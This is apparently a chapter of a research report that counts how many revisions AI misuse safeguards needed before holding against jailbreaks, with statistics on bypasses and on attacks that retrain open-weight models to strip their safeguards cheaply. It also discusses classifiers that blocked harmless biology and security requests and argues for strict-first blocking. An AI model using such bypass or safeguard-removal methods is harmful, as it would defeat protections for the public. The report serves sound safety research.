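For the August update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained little.

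The update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. In September, however, the company said the figure applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This narrower measure leaves out the research questions that the classifier still blocks, so the drop in all biology fallbacks may have been smaller than 85%.

Anthropic had meanwhile replaced Opus 4.8, the fallback model for biology, with the newer Opus 5. This made false positives less of a problem for honest users. It also gave a more capable model to anyone whose request the classifier had rightly blocked, though Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology and so less useful to a malicious user.

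### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards too. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let the new model look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or scan compiled programs still went to an Opus model.

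In June, Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Less than 12 weeks after the government's order, Anthropic let everyone use a more capable model for this kind of work, though the exploit in Amazon's report would still have been off limits. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and report them responsibly, so the change is consistent with what it said in June. The change also superseded part of the July repair.

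Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the safety margin became wider because the model was better at cyberattacks, but that false positives still fell below their level at the launch of Fable 5. A more accurate classifier could explain the drop. On the invented scale above, it would give most harmless requests scores close to zero, so fewer would fall inside even a wide margin. The new safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

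Anthropic also published scores that give some idea of how much the safeguards reduced performance. Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable scored 55.8% on a test of programming tasks and Mythos scored 60.9%. When the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, Opus 4.8 finished the task.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

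The successive reductions add up to a large change.

| Blocks, with the earlier version as 100 | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 before the change | 100 | 100 |
| After the August update | No change announced | 15 |
| Fable 5.1, September | 40 | 15 |
| Fable 5.2, November | 16 | 9 |

These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and, in biology, perhaps on different kinds of request. The cybersecurity baseline also seems to include the extra false positives from the July classifier, so some of the September improvement may only have reversed that increase.

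Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. For Fable 5.1, it ran its own adaptive tests and commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from Gray Swan. Pogorelec gives no comparable test results for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's work on its weapons classifiers suggests that a classifier can become more accurate and block less without becoming easier to beat. Fewer blocks alone are not evidence that this happened with Fable 5.2, because a more lenient classifier would also block less.

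### The pause of November

Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause, which delayed some launches, would last until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, because "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

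The statement appeared on 30 November in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Some news coverage confused this delay with the pause on releases, but only the pause was about the classifiers. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment in general, and Amodei said that no specific incident had caused it.

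Amodei's remark is consistent with what Anthropic had said about Fable 5.2 earlier in the month. A classifier that is good enough for one model may be too weak for the next, because an attacker would gain more by jailbreaking the next one. A safeguard can therefore become inadequate without anyone breaking it, which makes it harder to say that it has held.

Amodei did not name an attack or test result that had revealed the problem, or say when the releases would resume. In April, Anthropic had also kept a model from the public until its safeguards were ready, which took about two months. It had since gained half a year of experience with Fable's classifiers in public use, but still judged them insufficient for the next releases.

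### One tightening and three loosenings

| Date, 2026 | Change | Prompted by | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Limits on AI research made visible | Complaints about secrecy | Neither |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Amazon's report of a bypass | Tightening |
| 7 August | Biology classifier retrained | Too many false positives | Loosening |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 allows vulnerability finding and blocks less | Too many false positives | Loosening |
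| 9 November | Fable 5.2 blocks less in both subjects | Too many blocks | Loosening |
| 30 November | Pause on new releases disclosed | Classifiers too weak for stronger models | No revision yet |

Fable 5.1 also made distillation harder by blocking a known technique for extracting the model's reasoning. The count excludes this change because it protects Anthropic's model from copying and does not stop harmful answers.

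Anthropic revised the cybersecurity safeguards once after a failure and loosened them twice. It also loosened the biology safeguards twice, but they had no confirmed failure. These figures are minimums because Anthropic may have made smaller changes without announcing them.

The cybersecurity safeguards met standard 1 after one revision, because the technique in Amazon's report now almost always fails. Standard 2 would require a test of the new classifier against variants of that technique, and Anthropic has not published one. The pre-release bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, so the first version met standard 3 against them without revision. But the bounty hunters, like FAR.AI in July, tested the safeguards before all three loosenings, when the safeguards blocked far more than they do now. The current safeguards can be said to have held only since 9 November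 at the earliest, less than four weeks before this record ends.

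## How many revisions the record shows

Across seventeen lineages, the number of revisions ranged from zero to at least 14. Most safeguards stopped the reported attack after one or two revisions. Only one safeguard is known to have also stopped later attacks of the same class, and none is known to have withstood a full test by UK AISI.

In the last three columns of the table, a plain number is how many revisions the safeguard needed to meet the standard. ">2" means it still failed after two revisions, and a dash means nobody has published a test that settles the matter. Numbers in brackets are loosenings.

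| Safeguard | First version | Revisions | Time covered | Standard 1: reported attack fails | Standard 2: same class fails | Standard 3: no universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's refusals | November 2022 | 1 to 5 (+1) | 12 months | 1 | >1 | >1 |
| GPT-4's refusals | March 2023 | 1 | 3 months | >1 | >1 | >0 |
| Claude's refusals of role play | 2023 or earlier | 1 | Unknown | 1 | 1 | >1 |
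| Bing Chat's conversation limit | February 2023 | 1 (+4) | 1 month | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 2025 | 1 | 4 days | 1 | – | – |
| Grok's text answers | February 2025 | 4 to 6 (+1) | 5 months | 1 | >3 | – |
| Grok's image editing | January 2026 | 2 | 1 month | >2 | >2 | >2 |
| Gemini against prompt injection | Gemini 2.0 | 2 or more | Over a year | 2 | >2 | – |
| Claude in Chrome | August 2025 | 2 or more | About a year | 2 | >1 | – |
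| ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025 | 1 or more | 2 months | – | – | – |
| Sangfor's classifier | Before April 2026 | 14 or more | 2 months | 1 | – | – |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | 2024 | 2 to 5 (+1) | 17 months | 1 | >1 | 2 to 5 |
| OpenAI's biology monitors | May 2025 | 5 to 8 | 14 months | 1 | >4 | 5 |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards | April 2026 | 2 or more | 3 months | 2 | >1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek's refusals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | One model to the next | >0 | >0 | >0 |
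| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier | June 2026 | 1 (+2) | 6 months | 1 | – | 0 |
| Fable 5's biology classifier | June 2026 | 0 (+2) | 6 months | – | – | 0 |

Some of these entries are inferences. OpenAI published no count for its cybersecurity safeguards, so one revision is inferred from the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and another from the jailbreaks that UK AISI found before GPT-5.6's launch. Gemini is listed with two revisions because recent Gemini models resist attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google must have improved something after training that model. Wei and colleagues inferred Claude's single revision from how the model behaved.

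For Anthropic's weapons classifiers, the last column leaves out the 2024 prototype, which met the standard with no revisions but refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The prompt injection lineages have no entry in that column because their testers measured how often attacks worked and did not look for one jailbreak that works on most requests. xAI's refusal training from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7 is not in the table because nobody outside the company knows how many revisions it had.

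### A range for each standard

Of the fourteen lineages with evidence on standard 1, eleven met it, eight after one revision and three after two. Grok's image editing still failed after two revisions. A developer who only wants to stop a reported attack can therefore expect one or two revisions, and occasionally more. Sangfor's 14 revisions fit this pattern, because each dealt with a different threat and one revision per threat was usually enough.

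Meeting Standard 2 takes at least one revision, with no known upper limit. Of the eleven lineages with evidence, only Claude's refusals of role play met it, although one role-play prompt still worked on 9% of requests. The other ten were still failing when last tested, including OpenAI's biology monitors after four rounds of repair.

The range for standard 3 is zero to five revisions, but only against fairly weak attackers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that bounty hunters and internal testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards. Bounty hunters spent about 1,700 hours on the final weapons classifiers. The entries for Fable 5's biology classifier and for both of OpenAI's safeguards come from tests with FAR.AI's fixed set of 1,500 attacks. To hold against UK AISI, the biology monitors needed more than four revisions and the cybersecurity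 safeguards more than one, but the exact numbers are unknown.

A safeguard can meet standard 3 before it meets standard 1. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier had no known universal jailbreak at launch, but Amazon's narrow technique got past it within days. Narrow jailbreaks are much easier to find than universal ones, so a developer can truthfully report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak while it is still fixing narrow ones.

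### Lineages without a final count

Most of these lineages are unfinished. If a safeguard still fails after two revisions, it will need at least three, but nobody knows the final number. Statisticians call this right-censoring. When a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, researchers likewise know only that those patients survived at least that long.

Under standard 3, the five lineages with a final count needed 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5 revisions, using the lowest figure for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. The median is one, but it excludes five unfinished lineages that were still failing after zero, one or two revisions. Excluding them biases the estimate downward, because a safeguard that needs many revisions is more likely to be unfinished when the record ends.

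The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, includes unfinished cases until their records end. At each revision, it calculates the share of lineages still under observation that did not meet the standard at that point. Multiplying these shares up to a given revision gives the estimated share of all safeguards that would still be failing after it.

| Revisions | Lineages under observation | Met standard 3 here | Record ends here | Estimated share still failing |
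|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 80% × 5/6 = 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4's and DeepSeek's refusals, for example, count among the ten lineages in the first row but not in later rows, because their records don't show what one more revision would have achieved. The estimated share still failing drops below half at two revisions, so the median is two. If Anthropic's weapons classifiers needed five revisions instead of two, the share stays at 67% until the fifth revision and the median is five. Including the unfinished lineages therefore raises the median from one to between two and five.

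The table implies that 56% of safeguards would meet standard 3 within two revisions, but with only ten lineages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 97%. The final zero depends entirely on OpenAI's biology monitors and does not mean that five revisions are always enough.

By the same calculation, 62% of lineages meet standard 1 after one revision and 90% after two. For standard 2, the figure is 10% after one revision. No other lineage has met that standard, so there is no median to report.

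The method also assumes that the lineages that drop out would have needed about as many revisions as those that stay. This is doubtful here, because DeepSeek left its new model open to a public jailbreak for the old one, and xAI's image restrictions failed against plain requests. Both companies would probably have needed more revisions than Anthropic or OpenAI, and if so, the estimate is too low.

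Success under standard 3 can also be temporary, unlike a death in a medical trial. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks for its models eventually. The company is still changing its safeguards, so the two zeros for Fable 5 could rise.

### How often a first version holds

Testers got past the first usable version of the safeguard, or a later version that should have been stronger, in ten lineages: the refusals of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek; Grok's image editing; Gemini and Claude in Chrome; Anthropic's weapons classifiers; and OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

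Ten failures out of ten do not prove that first versions always fail. Suppose that each first version has the same chance *p* of holding. The chance that all *k* of them fail is then (1 − *p*)^*k*. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

For *k* = 10 the bound is about 26%. If one in four first versions held, ten failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time. If one in ten held, it would happen 35% of the time, so the record cannot rule out a modest success rate. FAR.AI's limit of about three undiscovered jailbreaks per thousand combinations comes from the same reasoning with *k* = 1,000.

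The formula treats the ten lineages as independent, but they come from five developers. OpenAI made four of the safeguards and Anthropic three, and each company reused staff and methods. If each developer counts once, *k* is 5 and the bound rises to 45%.

The answer also depends on whether Fable 5's classifiers count as first versions. They protected a new model, but Anthropic had already worked on classifiers for almost two years. If they do count, there are two successes in twelve, with an upper bound of 44%.

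### Did Anthropic's weapons classifiers get harder to break?

A safeguard can improve without meeting any of the three standards. For four of Anthropic's systems, Cunningham and colleagues report the number of attempts and the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions. From these counts, we can calculate how much of the fall in the rate could be luck.

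The Poisson distribution describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. It gives a range of underlying rates compatible with each count.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
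| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The final system's interval covers most of the last generation's. Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, however, so it is better to compare the two systems directly. Together they had 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 attempts, and 22% of those attempts were against the final system. If both systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the final system, which would have had about three. The chance of it having one or none is:

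0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 = 0.030 + 0.119 ≈ 0.15

This is a one-sided *p*-value. If the safeguards had not improved, a fall at least this large would still happen by chance about one time in seven. Researchers usually want a *p*-value below 0.05 before they call a difference established, so the improvement is plausible but uncertain. The *p*-value would have been 0.04 if testers had found no vulnerability in the final system, and about 0.05 if they had made twice as many attempts and found two.

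The evidence is somewhat stronger for the change in design. The three later systems, which all read the answer together with the question, had a combined eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.8 per 100,000. The one-sided *p*-value against the last generation is 0.045. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't plan this comparison before the tests, and trying several groupings afterwards will often produce a *p*-value below 0.05.

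These intervals are also probably too narrow. The Poisson distribution assumes that vulnerabilities are found independently, but one skilled tester may find several, or use one discovery to reach the next. Chance then affects the counts more than the calculation allows for.

For the last two systems, Anthropic introduced sample questions and a higher top reward, which should have made successful attacks more likely, but other changes to the bounty programme could have lowered the measured rate of vulnerabilities per attempt. Anthropic cut the reward for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so testers had less reason to develop or submit an attack that worked on six of the eight. It also stopped deducting credits for attempts, which encourages casual attempts and so lowers the rate even if the classifier is no better. The published figures are not enough to determine which effect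 was larger.

### Predicting the faults that nobody has found

Software engineers use reliability growth models to estimate how many faults remain in a program after testing, based on how quickly testers find new ones. If testers find a fault every hour at first and later only one a week, few easily found faults are probably left.

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest of these models in 1972. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, sets out its assumptions. A program starts with *N* faults, and each has the same constant chance *φ* of causing a failure in any hour. Programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure, without adding new ones. The failure rate is then proportional to the number of faults left:

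failure rate = *φ* × (*N* − faults removed)

If a system has ten faults and each has a 1% chance per hour of causing a failure, the first failure takes ten hours on average. After five repairs, the next failure takes 20 hours, and the last fault takes 100 hours to appear.

In the Goel–Okumoto model, *N* is the number of faults that testers would find on average if they went on forever. The actual number found by any given time varies by chance around this curve:

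expected failures by time *t* = *N* × (1 − e^(−*φt*))

On this curve, the number of failures shrinks by the same proportion in each period of equal length. Suppose testers find six faults in the first 100 hours and two in the next 100. The number has fallen to a third, so the model predicts two-thirds of a fault in the following 100 hours, then two-ninths, and so on. The total comes to nine, and testers have already found eight, which leaves one fault to find.

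With such a number for a language model's safeguards, a developer could say how many universal jailbreaks remained and how much more testing it would take to find them. But the assumptions behind it are much less realistic when people attack a safeguard on purpose.

*Function Based Nonlinear Least Squares and Application to Jelinski–Moranda Software Reliability Model* (2011) lists the assumption that each fault is as likely to appear in testing as in real use. This is the most important assumption to fail for safeguards. It is reasonable for an accounting program, whose users run into faults by accident. A fault that affects one input in a billion hardly matters there. But an attacker looks for that input and can then use it every time, so the fault's rarity in ordinary use is a poor measure of its danger.

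Safeguards also have no fixed number of faults. A more capable model can bring new ones, as GPT-4 did. New attack methods can turn a harmless quirk into a jailbreak, and loosening a classifier may let through requests it used to block. Some reliability models allow for unlimited faults. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) includes one of them, the Musa–Okumoto model, which uses a logarithmic curve that rises more and more slowly but never levels off. It still assumes that discoveries become steadily rarer, which may not happen if attackers get better tools.

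The models also subtract each fault from the total after one repair, but repairs to safeguards, such as OpenAI's apparent fix for DAN, are less reliable than that. If a repair doesn't remove a fault, the fault can go on causing failures even though the model no longer counts it. Retraining can also change how a safeguard responds to requests unrelated to the reported attack.

Finally, the discoveries are not independent, since users built new versions of DAN from old ones. The attackers' skill also varies. Google's attacking agents broke many more scenarios once they ran on a newer model. In a reliability model, this would appear as a sudden increase in faults, although the defending model had not changed.

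Most of these problems make the predictions too optimistic, but improving attackers can make them too pessimistic. If testers improve as fast as the safeguard does, discoveries come at a steady pace and hide the safeguard's improvement. The reported times for breaking Anthropic's four systems rose from 27 hours to 100 and then fell to about 30. They don't all measure the same kind of attack, but they show no steady slowdown in discoveries. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* warns that the models may give unreasonable results when the data show no such trend.

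Pai also describes a more cautious method, by Bishop and Bloomfield, that doesn't need every fault to be equally easy to find. A fault that shows up often will probably have appeared already, and one that almost never shows up does little harm. The worst are those in between, with an average waiting time about equal to the testing time *t*. For a program that started with *N* faults, the expected failure rate after that time is at most:

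*N* / (e × *t*), where e ≈ 2.718

Anthropic's testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system. If it had started with ten faults, the bound on its failure rate would be one failure every 472 hours of similar testing. With 100 faults, it would be one every 47 hours. The bound rises further if it takes several failures for the developer to find and fix a fault. Nobody can say whether ten or 100 is the better guess. The bound also assumes that the inputs stay the same over time, but an adaptive attacker changes them.

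Pai quotes a warning by Brocklehurst and Littlewood that, even for ordinary software, no model is accurate in all circumstances and users cannot tell in advance which one will suit their data. Pai adds that the usual ways of fitting these models become unstable when there are few failures. Most of the lineages here have fewer than ten recorded failures, so fitting a curve to them would give a number that looks precise but has little data to support it.

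### Which way the errors push

The table includes famous failures but mostly omits safeguards that never failed, which pushes the estimate up. For standard 3, the Kaplan–Meier median would fall from two to zero if the table included six more safeguards that had been tested and had held from the start. Safeguards that nobody has seriously attacked wouldn't count towards those six, even if the product is popular.

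Harder tests also raise the number of revisions. The count for Claude in Chrome would probably have stopped at one if Anthropic had not brought in stronger attackers. A developer who repeats the same test needs fewer revisions before the safeguard counts as having held. The prepared attacks on OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards have this effect in the table, where one revision was enough against FAR.AI but not against UK AISI.

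The estimate of how many revisions were needed will be too low if the underlying model is replaced by one that is easier to protect. If GPT-5.5 resists jailbreaks partly because of its general training, its biology monitors will seem to have needed fewer revisions than they would have on an older model. A more capable model can also be harder to protect, so the estimate could occasionally be too high.

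Merging updates that answered the same failure pushes it down too, as do changes that developers never announced.

The choice of where a lineage begins may affect the result most. The table starts Fable 5's classifiers at zero, although Anthropic had learned from the failures of earlier ones. Treating the two Fable 5 lineages as continuations of older work and leaving them out removes both zeros from the calculation for standard 3. The median of the remaining eight lineages is five revisions, whether Anthropic's weapons classifiers needed two or five.

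## Safeguards that cannot be revised after release

Most of the safeguards counted so far ran on their developers' computers, so a developer could replace a broken version for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The developer cannot change downloaded copies, so any revisions the safeguard needs have to come before release.

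### Why publishing the weights ends revision

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Even if OpenAI stopped offering that model or published a better one, people could keep using and sharing the copies they already had.

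Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also leave out the classifiers. The developer doesn't see those conversations, so it cannot ban anyone or notice that a jailbreak is spreading. Only the safeguards inside the weights remain, and users can retrain the weights.

Most people who misuse an open-weight model don't need to know how to retrain it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for others to download. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

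### Safeguards built to survive retraining

Ordinary refusal training is cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model, with less than $200 of computing. Other researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive retraining.

One of the best-known attempts to make safeguards withstand retraining is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The method first scrambles a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. It then simulates attackers who retrain the model, and adjusts the weights so that their retraining recovers less. TAR was tested against 28 attackers, and the paper reports that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of retraining, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

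Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran three of those attacks five times each, using the code from the safeguard's inventors and changing only the random element. The inventors had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and one partly succeeded. In the new tests, the best run of every attack raised the model's score on a hazardous biology test above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. Guessing would give 25%. An attacker whose first attempt fails can also rerun the attack.

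TAR also damaged the model. With the second version of TAR, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. The inventors published that version after they found a fault in the training data of the first. The first version still revealed much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost when Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions. The second version corrected this, but only for people who downloaded it.

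Newer tests have had similar results. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps at best. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, in nine ways, trying up to 40 settings for each combination. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a model that has lost its general abilities is of little use to a criminal. On a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, the worst attack raised every model above 0.74.

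Some defences against retraining also fail against attackers who don't retrain the model. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* describes two simpler attacks that need very little computing power. They raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence, and none of the results suggests a safeguard that would hold without later revision. According to the summary of Davies' talk on UK AISI's jailbreaking work, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

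### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. The strict version of the filter discarded any document with at least two, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version sent some of these documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

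The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Harmless retraining on encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier defences, but it didn't restore the knowledge that had been filtered out of these models.

Retraining on this scale is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the Deep Ignorance safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks in about 17 hours on two processors, or 8.5 processor-hours per attack. Maiwald and colleagues round this up to ten and assume a price of $5 an hour, which gives $50.

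The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, but getting that text may be the real obstacle. The research dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Nobody has measured how good the data would need to be.

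Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, and this had a larger effect on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Retraining on the missing data reversed nearly all the loss in language modelling and mutation prediction. Retraining cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest.

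Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions well when the prompt contained the relevant scientific text. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

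Removing only part of the dangerous data seems to achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the full amount. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the data and also trained the model at intervals to get worse at predicting the unwanted text. The test used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much retraining data to restore that knowledge as with filtering alone. Nobody has tested whether the same factor applies to the $50 attack on Deep Ignorance, but if it did, the computing cost would be $1,000, which might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

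### Retraining the model before release

Since somebody will probably remove the safeguards, a developer can remove them first to see how dangerous the resulting model is. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

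OpenAI first rewarded its open-weight model gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. The company then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges. In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group also judged the retrained gpt-oss to be below "High".

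This test doesn't depend on the safeguards holding, so failing to find a jailbreak cannot make the model look safer than it is. It also let OpenAI assess how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the other models, so gpt-oss's real advantage was probably even smaller.

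OpenAI's test result applies only to the attack methods of August 2025. Years later, someone can retrain a copy of the released model with better techniques or connect it to better tools. OpenAI also designed the test, set the danger level and decided whether to release the model, although an outside organisation, SecureBio, helped with some of the biology tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such tests before release.

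### Does red-teaming before release predict what happens afterwards?

Developers can also attack and repair a model repeatedly, releasing it only once testers stop finding failures. This can replace later revision only if good test results before release mean few failures afterward. The table lists seven cases in which the results before and after release are both known.

| Safeguard | Before release | Afterwards |
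|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's refusals, 2023 | Experts found failures, and OpenAI trained against them | The best combined jailbreak worked on 94% of test requests |
| TAR, 2024 | The inventors reported that it withstood thousands of steps | The same attacks worked when Qi and colleagues repeated them |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers, 2024–2025 | No universal jailbreak of the prototype in about 4,700 hours | One universal jailbreak of a later version in a week-long public demo |
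| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good test results, but some expert testers were uneasy | OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days |
| ChatGPT Agent's biology monitors, 2025 | Seven universal attacks, all patched | UK AISI got past every layer when OpenAI reused the monitors for GPT-5 |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, 2026 | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Amazon's narrow bypass within days, but no confirmed universal jailbreak |
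| Fable 5's biology classifier, 2026 | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | No confirmed failure |

Testers had found serious failures in two of the seven safeguards before release, and both failed again after release. The other five had mostly good test results, but four of them failed too. Good results were therefore a poor predictor of whether anyone would find a failure later. However, seven cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and safeguards that never caused trouble are probably underrepresented.

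The tests were more useful when later attacks resembled the earlier ones. Fable 5's bounty hunters looked for universal jailbreaks, and nobody has confirmed one since, but Amazon's researchers did find a narrow technique. Anthropic's prototype blocked far more ordinary traffic than the later version, so its good result was a poor predictor of the later version's performance.

Testers of an open-weight model would have to retrain it, because attackers will. They would also need to try ordinary jailbreaks, such as the old one that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Repeated testing can remove the failures that testers find, but in these cases it did not show that few were left.

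### Staged access

A developer can give selected outsiders access to a model on its own servers, where it can still revise the safeguards, before publishing the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai said that its new model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that during that time the company tested and strengthened its safeguards and gave early access only to selected security partners.

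The two-week delay gave the partners time to find problems while Z.ai could still fix them, but OpenAI needed months to repair its biology monitors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, present the GLM-5.3 release as a good example of staged access, but they don't say what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result.

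Casper and colleagues discuss ways for developers to keep some control for longer. A developer could publish most of a model and run the remaining layers on its own servers. The user's computer and the server would then have to exchange data repeatedly for every answer, which makes the model slower. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how hard this would be for a large model. Under all these arrangements, the developer can revise safeguards only while it withholds at least part of the model.

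### Starting strict

When a developer is unsure how strict to make a safeguard, it can block too much at first and loosen the safeguard later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. Starting strict is safer because users whose harmless questions were blocked can ask again after the developer fixes the mistake, but a revision can't take back weapon instructions that someone has already read.

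A simple comparison shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose needless refusals cost users an amount *c* each week, and the developer corrects them after *t* weeks. A looser start would avoid that cost but add a probability *p* of a disclosure that causes harm *H*. Starting strict is better if:

*c* × *t* < *p* × *H*

If, for illustration, unnecessary refusals cost $1 million a week for ten weeks and a disclosure would cause $10 billion in harm, starting strict is better when it prevents a disclosure that had more than a 0.1% chance of happening. The developer can reduce the cost of the refusals by correcting them sooner, but a correction after the disclosure doesn't reduce the harm. In practice, nobody knows the probability or the harm well, so the calculation is more useful for explaining this asymmetry than for making a decision.

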